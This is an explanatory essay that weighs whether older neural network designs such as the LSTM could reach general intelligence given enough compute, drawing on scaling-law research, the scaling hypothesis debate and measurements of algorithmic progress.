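# Could older learning architectures reach general intelligence with enough compute?

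## The question and its terms

Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that could learn and do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Most systems researchers now build toward that goal are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks come in many designs, some decades old. Some researchers think the ideas needed for general intelligence already exist and only need to be combined and run with far more computing power. Others expect general intelligence to require designs nobody has invented yet, or doubt that this approach will produce a mind at all.

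Part of the disagreement is about words. "Older architecture", "enough compute" and "general intelligence" can each mean several things, and people can easily defend the claim in one sense with evidence that applies only to another.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, encoded as numbers. It then multiplies and adds these numbers, applies simple nonlinear functions to the results, and produces an answer, also encoded as numbers. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are useless. Training changes the parameters until the answers improve.

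Training requires a measure of error. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the standard account, in which a loss function measures the gap between the network's output and the correct output, and learning is the search for parameter values that make the average loss small. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave that token one chance in ten, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so here it is 10, corresponding to one chance in ten.

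The search itself goes by small steps. For each parameter θ, the computer works out how much the loss L would change if θ moved slightly (the gradient) and then moves θ the other way:

θ ← θ − η · ∂L/∂θ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Suppose raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the loss by 0.002. The gradient is then 0.2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight drops by 0.02. The computer does this for every weight and repeats the process, perhaps hundreds of thousands of times. This is gradient descent, and people on all sides of the dispute over older architectures almost always take it for granted. Because a network can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, the loss that matters is the loss on examples not used in training.

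### Four architectures

A network's architecture is the fixed set of operations it applies to its input, and the order in which it applies them. Four architectures are relevant to this question.

The multilayer perceptron is the simplest of the older architectures. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. Single-layer versions date back to the 1950s, but hidden layers, those between input and output, were hard to train because the training data don't specify what a hidden unit should output. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) popularized a solution called backpropagation, which carries the error from the output back through the layers to compute a gradient for each hidden weight. Through this training, the hidden units come to represent useful features of the task.

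A multilayer perceptron has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. LeCun and colleagues point out that training would give the same result if the pixels of every image were rearranged in the same way. A convolutional network builds in the layout by sliding one small filter across the whole image, so that a detector for, say, a vertical edge uses the same weights everywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima had a network with a similar structure in 1979, though he did not train it by backpropagation. In LeNet-5, the digit reader that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998, each filter in the first layer covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and so has 25 weights and one constant. Because the same weights are reused across the image, the network has only about 60,000 parameters for its 345,308 connections.

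Text and speech arrive in sequence, and recurrent networks read them that way, one step at a time, carrying forward a summary of what came before. The trouble is in the training. The error signal has to travel back through every step, and at each one it gets multiplied by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the signal to less than a thirty-thousandth; with 1.1 they blow it up almost 14,000 times. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, got round this with a memory cell that feeds back into itself with a weight of exactly 1:

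new memory = old memory + input gate × new content

The error can then pass back through the cell without fading. The input gate is a number that the network learns to set near 0 to protect the memory and near 1 to write to it. An output gate controls reading in the same way. This network, the LSTM, learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart on artificial tasks. In 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, which lets the cell clear its memory.

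The transformer drops the step-by-step reading. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it around attention, a weighted sum over positions in the text. Each position produces a query, a key and a value, all lists of numbers. The network compares one position's query with the keys of the others, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes the average of the values under those weights:

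Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for the whole text, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that turns raw scores into weights. In "the key to the cabinets was lost", the position of "was" can put most of its weight on "key", no matter how many words separate them. When the model writes text, a mask hides the later positions, so each position uses only those before it.

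Vaswani and colleagues compare the designs by how much work a layer takes, how much of that work can run in parallel, and how long a path a signal has to travel between distant positions. In a recurrent layer, information needs up to n steps to cross a text of n tokens, and the steps have to happen in order. In an attention layer, it crosses in one step and all positions can be processed at once, but the work grows with the square of the text's length. This parallelism suits the chips used to train networks, which do thousands of operations at once. Two networks can therefore use the same amount of arithmetic and still take very different amounts of time, so a comparison that counts only arithmetic favors the LSTM.

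### Architecture, recipe, data and compute

A trained model is the product of its architecture and of several other choices, and claims about "better algorithms" often run them together. The smaller transformer that Vaswani and colleagues trained to translate English into German shows what goes where:

- Architecture: six layers to read the English sentence and six to write the German one, each 512 numbers wide, with eight attention operations side by side.
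- Training recipe: Adam (a refined form of gradient descent), a learning rate that climbs for the first 4,000 steps and then decays, and dropout, which randomly blanks a tenth of the values in training to discourage memorizing.
- Data: about 4.5 million pairs of sentences.
- Compute: 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, which took eight graphics chips 12 hours.

This model scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A bigger version of the same architecture, with about seven times the compute, scored 28.4. An earlier convolutional translator had used about three times the smaller transformer's compute and scored 25.2. Much of the transformer's advantage probably comes from its architecture, but the two teams also used different training methods, and the published scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

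The training recipe can make a large difference even when the kind of network stays the same. A common rule of thumb, also used in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), puts training compute at C ≈ 6ND, for N parameters and D tokens of text. A fixed compute budget can therefore train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports a test of this choice. The researchers predicted that, with the compute used to train the language model Gopher, a model a quarter of the size trained on four times the text would do better. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher. By the rule of thumb, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

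*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" to mean architecture and recipe together. That makes sense for measuring total progress, but we need to separate the two to ask whether older architectures could reach general intelligence with enough compute.

### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data or the compute grows, and some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For compute, the curve is usually written like this:

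L(C) = E + a·C^(−α)

C is the training compute, and L(C) is the loss a model reaches with it. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Part of the floor comes from the text itself, because no reader can know which of several sensible words a writer picked. The constant a sets the size of the excess above the floor, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast that excess shrinks as compute grows.

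Ten times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α). Gundlach and colleagues subtract a floor of 1.9 in their experiments. With that floor and an illustrative loss of 2.9, the excess is 1.00. If the exponent is 0.15, ten times the compute multiplies the excess by about 0.71, which lowers the loss to 2.61. Another factor of ten lowers the loss to 2.40 and the excess to about 0.50, so halving the excess takes roughly a hundred times the compute.

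The exponent matters enormously. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by OpenAI's GPT-3 language model of 2020, works with the formula 2.57·C^(−0.048), in which C counts days of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-3 took 3,640 of those, which gives a loss of 1.73. A tenfold step lowers that to 1.55, and halving it would take nearly two million times the compute. (The formula has no floor, and leaving out the floor tends to push the fitted exponent down, so 0.048 and 0.15 are not directly comparable.)

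Architecture can affect more than one parameter of this law. A design that lowers *a* reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale. A design that raises *α* gives a proportional saving that grows with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found signs that the transformer has this kind of advantage over the LSTM. A design might also have a higher floor, and then no amount of compute would close the gap.

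*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the curve as a local empirical fit, because different experiments give different slopes. Loss also measures only average prediction error. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the claim that error falls as a power law of compute from the claim that new cognitive abilities appear as error falls. They argue that only the claim about error is falsifiable, since nobody has said exactly which abilities should appear and when. That seems right about the general claim about abilities, but a forecaster who named an ability and the amount of compute needed for it would be making a testable prediction.

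### What "older" can mean

On the strictest reading, an older architecture is one from before 2017, such as the multilayer perceptron, the convolutional network or the LSTM. *The Scaling Hypothesis* claims that even recurrent networks "probably would've worked" for GPT-3, on the grounds that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency.

People also use the word for the transformer itself, kept essentially as it was. Engineers have replaced many of its parts since 2017, so this use depends on which changes count as essential. One possible test is whether the changes alter the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, restored early-style choices for four components, including the activation function (the curve each unit applies) and the way the network encodes word order, and got almost the same exponent. By that test, the modern versions of those four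 components do not together make a new architecture, at least at the sizes they tried.

The loosest reading covers any new arrangement of known components. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on taking "the right stuff, which already exists" and mixing it with a lot of data and compute. The essay sketches one such mixture, in which a very large transformer trained on text, video and robot data forms the core of an agent that learns and plans as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does.

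The problem with this reading is that the transformer would also count as a recombination. Researchers already used attention alongside recurrent networks before 2017, and Vaswani and colleagues took Adam, dropout and several other parts from earlier papers. If the transformer was only a recombination, it is hard to say what would count as a new idea, and the claim becomes nearly impossible to refute. To be testable, the claim needs a list of components drawn up in advance.

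### How strong the claim is

Someone who says that older architectures "could" reach general intelligence may mean that it is possible with unlimited compute, that it is possible with the amount of compute the world could supply, or that it is likely to happen that way. The first claim can be true even if the other two are false.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that some of the tests then used for recurrent networks were so easy that guessing weights at random until the network worked solved them faster than the learning methods being tested. Guessing needs no theory of learning, and with unlimited compute it would find any setting of the weights, including one that produces general intelligence if the network has one. But LeNet-5 has 60,000 parameters, and even if each could take only two values, there would be about 10^18,000 settings to try. A proof that guessing eventually succeeds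 is therefore no evidence that it is feasible. *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes the same point about AIXI, a mathematical scheme that solves AI in theory, and about its relatives, some of which would need computers bigger than the universe.

An architecture may also be unlikely to reach general intelligence even if it could do so at an affordable cost. Suppose the essay is right that recurrent networks would have worked in place of GPT-3. It also says that training large recurrent networks costs much more and is harder to spread across many machines. A laboratory that already has transformers would then have no reason to choose the more expensive option, and general intelligence might never come from an LSTM even though it could have. However, a convincing proof that an architecture cannot reach general intelligence with any amount of compute would also rule out claims that it could do so within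 a given budget, even though those claims sound more modest.

The scaling law shows roughly what evidence each version of the question requires. If compute is unlimited, only the floor E matters. If the budget has to be affordable, a and α matter just as much. Judging likelihood requires the same numbers for every rival design, plus some idea of what funders will choose.

### What would count as general intelligence

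The question assumes that we could recognize general intelligence. A benchmark definition makes this easy, because a system qualifies when it reaches a set score on a fixed test. But the system may not do as well on anything else. *ORQA* (2026), a framework for testing professional knowledge, points out that a high score on an abstract benchmark does not mean a model would help a mechanic or a nurse with questions from their work.

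A definition that covers all occupations requires much more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions and describes a group of economic ones, which require a system to do most or substantially all economically valuable work, at or above human level and more cheaply. These are closer to what people care about, but the paper finds that the leading example doesn't specify which occupations count, what quality they require or how much human supervision is allowed.

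The gap between the two is large. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) built a benchmark from the work of professionals in 44 occupations across nine sectors of the American economy, and found that the best models were approaching the experts in the quality of the finished product. A pass mark on that test would be a fairly demanding benchmark definition, but it would not measure performance in the hundreds of other occupations.

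The definition of general intelligence also affects which versions of the claim make sense. If general intelligence has to be cheaper than human labour, a system that needs a planet-sized computer does not have it, whatever it can do. The claim that older architectures could reach general intelligence with unlimited compute therefore needs a definition that leaves out cost.

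## The argument that simple learning and enough compute suffice

The optimistic view is usually called the scaling hypothesis. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen described a strong and a weak form of it. In the strong form, once researchers have a design they can enlarge more or less uniformly, they can keep training bigger networks on more varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data. In the weak form, which he ascribed to DeepMind as of 2020, general intelligence also needs very large models, but researchers must first find the right algorithm for each faculty, such as memory or exploration, and fit the pieces together.

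The case for the strong form has built up over some 25 years in the work of several people. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The brain shows that general intelligence can come from simple units and general learning rules.
2. A network's loss falls predictably as researchers add compute and data.
3. Low enough loss on broad data brings general ability.
4. Sufficiently flexible architectures differ in what they cost to train, but not in what they can finally reach.
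5. Methods that use more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge.

The argument depends on the first four points. The fifth is a track record, which matters mainly as a reason to believe the other four before anyone has run the experiment.

### Brains as evidence

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a physical system can be generally intelligent, since people are. The premise adds that the ingredients are simple, and part of the evidence for this is anatomical. In *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its mass. If so, evolution may have got from monkeys to people largely by enlarging an existing design. The genome also looks too small to specify the brain's wiring in detail, which leaves a lot to be learned.

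In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started from the retina, because its job is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar. A human retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A program needs around 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take about 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap machines to reach that in the 2020s.

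Moravec used the same measure to explain why AI had disappointed. Between 1960 and 1990 general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold, but AI researchers had less money per project and kept working with about 1 MIPS. He estimated that a housefly has the equivalent of about 100 MIPS. If that is right, thirty years of poor results are weak evidence about whether the ideas were any good. Chess was the exception because computer companies lent their best machines to it, and chess programs improved steadily to world-champion level.

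Moravec's 1998 estimate of 100 million MIPS for a brain is rough. He scaled up from the retina by volume. Scaling instead by the neuron counts in his paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would lower the estimate a hundredfold, to 1 million MIPS. An earlier estimate that he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* was a tenth of the 1998 figure. His check against chess adds little support. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction independently. The economist Robin Hanson found the paper hopeful enough to reconsider his own timescales, but Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, faulted it for not answering objections.

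A bigger difficulty is that hardware powerful enough to match a brain still needs a program to run. We know roughly what the retina computes, but not what most of the rest of the brain does. Moravec's answer was that learning would increasingly supply the program. This had already happened in text-reading software. At 10 MIPS, programmers built the letter detectors by hand, but past 100 MIPS, the programs began to learn typestyles from examples.

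Jacob Cannell's net-compute model, from 2022, puts the learning into the arithmetic. It says that for flexible and efficient learners, capability follows the total computation spent during training or growing up:

P = C × T

Here C is the number of operations per cycle and T is the number of cycles. By this count, a honey bee reaches about 10¹⁷ operations, a raven 2 × 10²², GPT-3 3 × 10²³ and a human adult 10²⁵. The ranking looks roughly right. Cannell expected AI to match people sometime between 2026 and 2032.

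Much depends, however, on Cannell's assumption that the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second are equivalent to 10¹⁶ operations in an artificial network. If each event counted as one operation, thirty years of human life would come to about 10²³ operations, less than GPT-3 used. The list also includes the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed about 5,000 times the human total and learned nothing. The model therefore depends heavily on the condition that a system be "flexible and efficient", and whether older architectures meet that condition is the question in dispute. Cannell thinks new algorithms may be needed, but expects ideas to be cheap compared with the hardware for testing them.

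### Falling loss

*larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay by a sceptic, says the enthusiasts' argument starts with the claim that loss will keep falling as models scale up. Lowering loss requires only more compute and data, not new concepts, so they argue that somebody will do it.

This premise is the best supported. GPT-3 followed the curves that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted, several orders of magnitude beyond their data. According to an OpenAI report that Patel quotes, the company predicted the performance of GPT-4, the next model in the series, from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Claims about the size of the gains need some care. *The Scaling Hypothesis* claims that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms and the formula behind the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by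 about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73.

Scaling along a regular curve still requires enough data. Patel's essay is a debate between a believer and a sceptic, and the sceptic first argues that there is too little data. By admittedly rough extrapolation, training an AI to write a sound scientific paper would take 10³⁵ FLOP. With Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the rule C ≈ 6ND gives a requirement of about 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens. The sceptic estimates that this is 100,000 times more data than exists, and that reusing text or adding video could not close the gap.

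The believer replies that models can make their own data. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries. If a computer can check the answer, trainers can reward the successful attempt, and the success rate rises until the model can solve harder problems. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does instead of from examples of what to do. It is now much harder to argue, as the sceptic could in 2023, that nobody has shown reinforcement learning adding to a language model's underlying abilities. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the reinforcement-learning pioneer, Patel pointed to models at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

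Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to act in the world to learn the consequences of its actions. That leaves the data problem solved in some fields but not in others. The premise also has to cover learning through practice with rewards, but the well-known scaling curves measure how well a model predicts human text, not how quickly such practice improves it.

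### From prediction to ability

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues that a model gets better at thinking as it gets better at predicting text, which he calls the pretraining thesis. He follows a model through training, measuring its loss in bits per character with figures meant only as illustration. An untrained model needs 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers that to about 5, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together to just under 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense, but people manage about 0.7. At 2 bits, the model still lacks the hard skills, such as remembering which character has died or working out what each guest at a dinner believes about the others.

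Mistakes like these barely affect the average loss. In a 70-character sentence where a name settles whether the pronoun is "he" or "she", a model that guesses at random loses one bit on the pronoun, or about 0.014 bits per character. So a tiny fall in loss late in training can accompany a real gain in understanding.

A network might reduce its prediction error just by memorizing examples. Gwern thinks it does at first, because memorizing is quick. But a table of memorized sums has to grow with every new example, while a rule for addition stays the same size, so with enough varied data the rule becomes the more compact way to predict. Some evidence fits this account. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. In an experiment Patel describes, researchers trained a transformer only on move lists from the board game Othello, and could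 then reconstruct the state of the board from the network's internal activations.

Gwern did not find the thesis convincing before GPT-3. He thought it might be true in principle but useless in practice, since training might need more text than exists or the model might keep collecting facts forever. Patel's sceptic makes a similar complaint about test scores. Many questions in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam for language models, ask for facts that a web search would turn up, so rising scores could reflect memory. *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that abstract reasoning would stay weak compared with the models' other skills. The Olympiad results count against that forecast, but they are weaker evidence for the pretraining thesis if reinforcement learning supplied part of the skill.

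In their interview, Patel suggested to Sutton that a network would have to build a model of the world to imitate trillions of words of internet text. Sutton rejected this. He said a language model learns to predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. In his view, the network copies people, who do have a model of the world. The Othello result supports Patel, at least for a small world whose state can be worked out entirely from the text. It is weaker evidence about kitchens or companies, where much of what matters is never written down.

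It is also unclear how low a model's prediction error must be for general intelligence. In 2020 Gwern guessed that GPT-3's error was about twice a human's, and that closing the gap would take 2.2 million times its compute and cost about $10 trillion. Three years later Patel's sceptic assumed that models already beat people at predicting the next token. If that is right, models reached human-level error without reaching general intelligence.

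Gwern can answer this objection because he asks for a model that predicts every string as well as a person could. A model can predict better than people on average because it is better at names, facts and spelling, yet still do worse on the passages that take thought. But a scaling law describes only the average, so it can't be used to predict when the model will catch up on those passages. That seems to me the weakest point in the argument.

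### Cost and reach

Gwern put forward an early form of this premise in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where he argued that the transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. He has since extended the point to the biases built into every architecture, such as a convolutional network's assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. He thinks the biases of current designs stop mattering at a fairly modest scale, as long as signals and gradients can pass through the network without exploding or vanishing. By modest he means training budgets of millions to billions of dollars. His examples include GANs, a type of image generator that the field had largely abandoned as unstable and that worked well once someone scaled it up.

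Although he is one of the best-known defenders of scaling, he is also quite certain that there are hugely better architectures than today's, with better constants and exponents in their scaling laws. The two views are compatible because today's designs may be similar enough to reach much the same results, while something far better remains undiscovered.

Even if two designs differ only in how much compute they need, the difference can be very large. Suppose they start with the same loss and have the same floor, below which more compute cannot reduce the loss, but one has a scaling exponent of 0.15 and the other 0.10. To halve the loss above that floor, the better design needs about 100 times the compute and the worse one about 1,000 times. To cut it to an eighth, they need about a million and a billion times. In theory, both can reach that loss, but the worse design now needs about a thousand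 times as much compute as the better one, and the ratio keeps growing as the target loss falls. Measurements of real exponents therefore matter more here than any argument about what a network could reach with unlimited compute.

If current architectures really are alike, they may share a defect, and Sutton thinks they do. He told Patel that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but nothing in it favours a solution that generalizes to new ones. When networks do generalize well, he said, it is because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. He pointed out that training a network on something new often destroys what it had already learned. Patel replied that language models had gone from struggling with basic sums to solving many kinds of Olympiad problems, which looks like generalization. Sutton doubted it, partly because nobody knows what the models had already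 seen, and partly because a problem with only one solution doesn't test whether a learner favours solutions that generalize. His complaint about forgetting is harder to dismiss, since a system that can't keep learning while in use would fall short of most definitions of general intelligence. Compute might fix this, but the premise gives no reason to think so.

### Computation against human knowledge

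Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation win in the end, and by a wide margin. He described a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search or learning. He gave four examples:

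- In chess, deep search on special hardware beat Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with the addition of learning from self-play.
- In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical models.
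- In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

Sutton's examples all come from fields where scaling won. He doesn't list general methods that used a lot of compute and failed, so the examples don't show how often such methods succeed. *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, mentions two wider checks: a review of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to the lesson's principles, and a reinforcement learning study in which general ways of stabilizing training beat improvements specific to reinforcement learning. These checks help somewhat, but papers accepted by a conference are also a selected group.

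The examples also involve more than simple learning and compute. According to Moravec, Deep Blue relied on a large database of openings and endgames and on scoring functions tuned with grandmasters. Sutton notes that learning played little part in Deep Blue, and that modern vision networks keep convolution, which builds in human knowledge about images. In speech recognition, deep learning displaced older statistical models that were also general methods. This history is good evidence against filling a system with facts and rules, but much weaker evidence that researchers can stop looking for better architectures, and Sutton never claimed that they could.

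Many people have nonetheless used Sutton's essay to justify scaling up language models. In 2025, Sutton told Patel that it was an interesting question whether these models are a case of the lesson. They use massive computation, he said, but they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, and the supply of human text is limited. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, as more general methods overtook earlier systems built on human knowledge.

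Patel asked why experience couldn't be added on top of a language model. Sutton granted that this was possible in principle, but said that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice because researchers get locked into it. A few days later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel maintained that imitation and reinforcement learning are continuous and complement each other. The Olympiad models give his view some support. Sutton called the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70 years.

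### Which version of the claim needs which premises

The narrow claim that an LSTM could reach general intelligence with unlimited compute doesn't depend on the historical record or on how fast loss falls. It does require that low loss brings general ability, that the lowest loss an LSTM can reach is low enough, and that the system has unlimited data or can generate its own. The brain gives this claim only limited support, because it shows that some network of simple units can be generally intelligent, but not that an LSTM can.

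If the budget has to be affordable, the argument depends on the rate of improvement. It also needs a stronger premise about flexible architectures, because the old design can't cost so much more than the best one that nobody could pay for it. The brain matters more as evidence here, since estimates like Moravec's and Cannell's are among the few guides to how high the cost might be, even if they are uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more.

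Anyone who claims that general intelligence will probably arrive this way also needs a reason to think no better design will get there first. Sutton's history gives some reason to bet on scalable methods, but it doesn't favour old ones over new ones. Gwern believes that much better architectures remain undiscovered, which counts against the LSTM and, to a lesser degree, against the transformer, since the transformer has money and engineers behind it. Patel put the chance of reaching general intelligence by 2040 at 70%, but that estimate assumed scaling, better hardware and algorithmic progress together, so the chance for an unchanged older architecture would have to be lower.

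## What a better architecture is worth in compute

The transformer is more efficient than the LSTM, but the size of its advantage may change with the amount of compute used. Researchers measure such advantages by compute-equivalent gain, which dates back to 2023 work by Tom Davidson and colleagues. If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute, its gain is 3.

Gundlach and colleagues replace that number with a function, because the saving may depend on scale. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new method needs only C/f(C) to reach the same loss, where f(C) is the gain. C is always the old method's compute. Mistakenly using the new method's compute instead can change the answer by a factor of ten for the LSTM and the transformer.

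### How the gain depends on scale

Take two scaling laws with the same floor E, one for each method. The methods reach the same loss when they have the same excess above the floor:

a_old · C^(−α_old) = a_new · (C/f)^(−α_new)

Solving for f gives:

f(C) = (a_old/a_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If the two methods have equal exponents, C is raised to the power zero, so the gain is constant. If the exponents are 0.10 for the old method and 0.15 for the new one, the power is one third, so a thousandfold increase in the old method's budget makes the gain ten times as large.

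Even a small constant-factor reduction in loss can be worth a lot of compute. If both methods' excess loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.1, a new method that lowers that loss by 10% is worth (1/0.9)¹⁰, or almost three times the compute.

All this assumes a shared floor. If the old method's floor is higher, the gain has no finite value for losses below it.

### An estimate from published models

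In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated the gain from all improvements together, without retraining the old networks. They collected results for more than 400 language models on standard text benchmarks. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they had the loss, date, parameter count and training data size they needed.

They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data count for more each year:

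L = (A/N^α) · e^(−r·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−s·t)

N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data and t the time in years since a reference date. The rates r and s measure algorithmic progress by how fast the error falls when N and D stay the same. In the best-supported version of the model, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues estimated the total gain from algorithms between 2014 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. They estimated that the compute used in training grew about a millionfold over the same years, so scaling contributed more than algorithms.

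Ho and colleagues also estimated how much of algorithmic progress came from the transformer. They assumed that the 103 transformers in their data had a loss lower by a fixed percentage than the 127 other models. They estimated this reduction at 4.6%, equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, with a wide interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times. The transformer would then account for about a fifth of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale.

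A fixed percentage off the loss is worth nearly the same compute gain at any scale. In Ho and colleagues' model, the transformer's gain is 6.6 at 10²² FLOP and 7.2 at 10²⁵. Their method could hardly have found a gain that grows much with scale, because the equation barely allows one. They also tried three variants that treat the exponents differently, including letting them change over time. These predicted held-out models almost as well as their preferred version, so the data couldn't really settle which treatment is right.

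They were fairly cautious about the 22,000 figure. No pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000, and they warned that some improvements might do little at small scale. Better algorithms and bigger budgets also arrived together, which confounds the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this kind of bias could lower it by about a factor of ten.

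### Training the old network again

Gundlach and colleagues went looking for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained three families of models on C4, a large collection of web text:

- an LSTM with a single layer, following good practice from just before the transformer;
- a "retro" transformer with early-style choices for four components;
- a "modern" transformer with the current versions of those components.

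The models were tiny by today's standards, with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. For each family, the researchers searched for good learning rates at 11 widths and fitted a curve to set the rates at other widths. They trained the LSTMs without the usual dropout because it hurt performance on this much data. In one check, the LSTM reached a loss of 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it. A full set of runs took about 12 hours on eight graphics chips of a 2017 design.

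Before comparing the families, the experiments changed one component at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer activation function was worth 1.17 times the compute, and a newer encoding of word order was worth 1.44 times. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range, to before each operation was worth 1.87 times. Using the Adam optimizer instead of gradient descent with momentum was worth 1.67 times, and changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

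Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. The separate gains from the retro transformer's four changes multiply to a factor of 3.55, but the combined gain was only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where the engine might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. For the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. Even with generous estimates from the literature for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts (a transformer that uses only some of its parameters on each token), the total at this scale came to about 76, far below 22,000.

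The scaling runs suggest that much of the rest might come from architectural gains that grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted how fast the excess fell as compute increased. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Replacing Adam with plain gradient descent left the transformer's exponent about the same.

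They then extended the fitted curves to historical compute budgets and estimated that, at 2017 levels, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 77-fold. In a comparison cited by Ho and colleagues, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation network with 61 times less compute, which provides a rough outside check on the 77-fold estimate.

For 2023 they used a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which reflects the trend among notable models and not the largest run of the year. At that budget the latest version of the paper puts the total gain over the LSTM at 3,360-fold. The first version, of November 2025, had 6,930-fold, and Gundlach and colleagues still give that figure in the abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The 3,360 is a product of three factors:

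- 352 for going from the LSTM to an early transformer;
- 3.7 for a better split of compute between model size and data;
- 2.6 for everything else, mostly an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts.

Since the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms. On that scale, the LSTM-to-transformer step accounts for 72% of the total, and the two largest factors together account for 88%. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, small untested improvements, or errors in the exponents may explain part of the gap.

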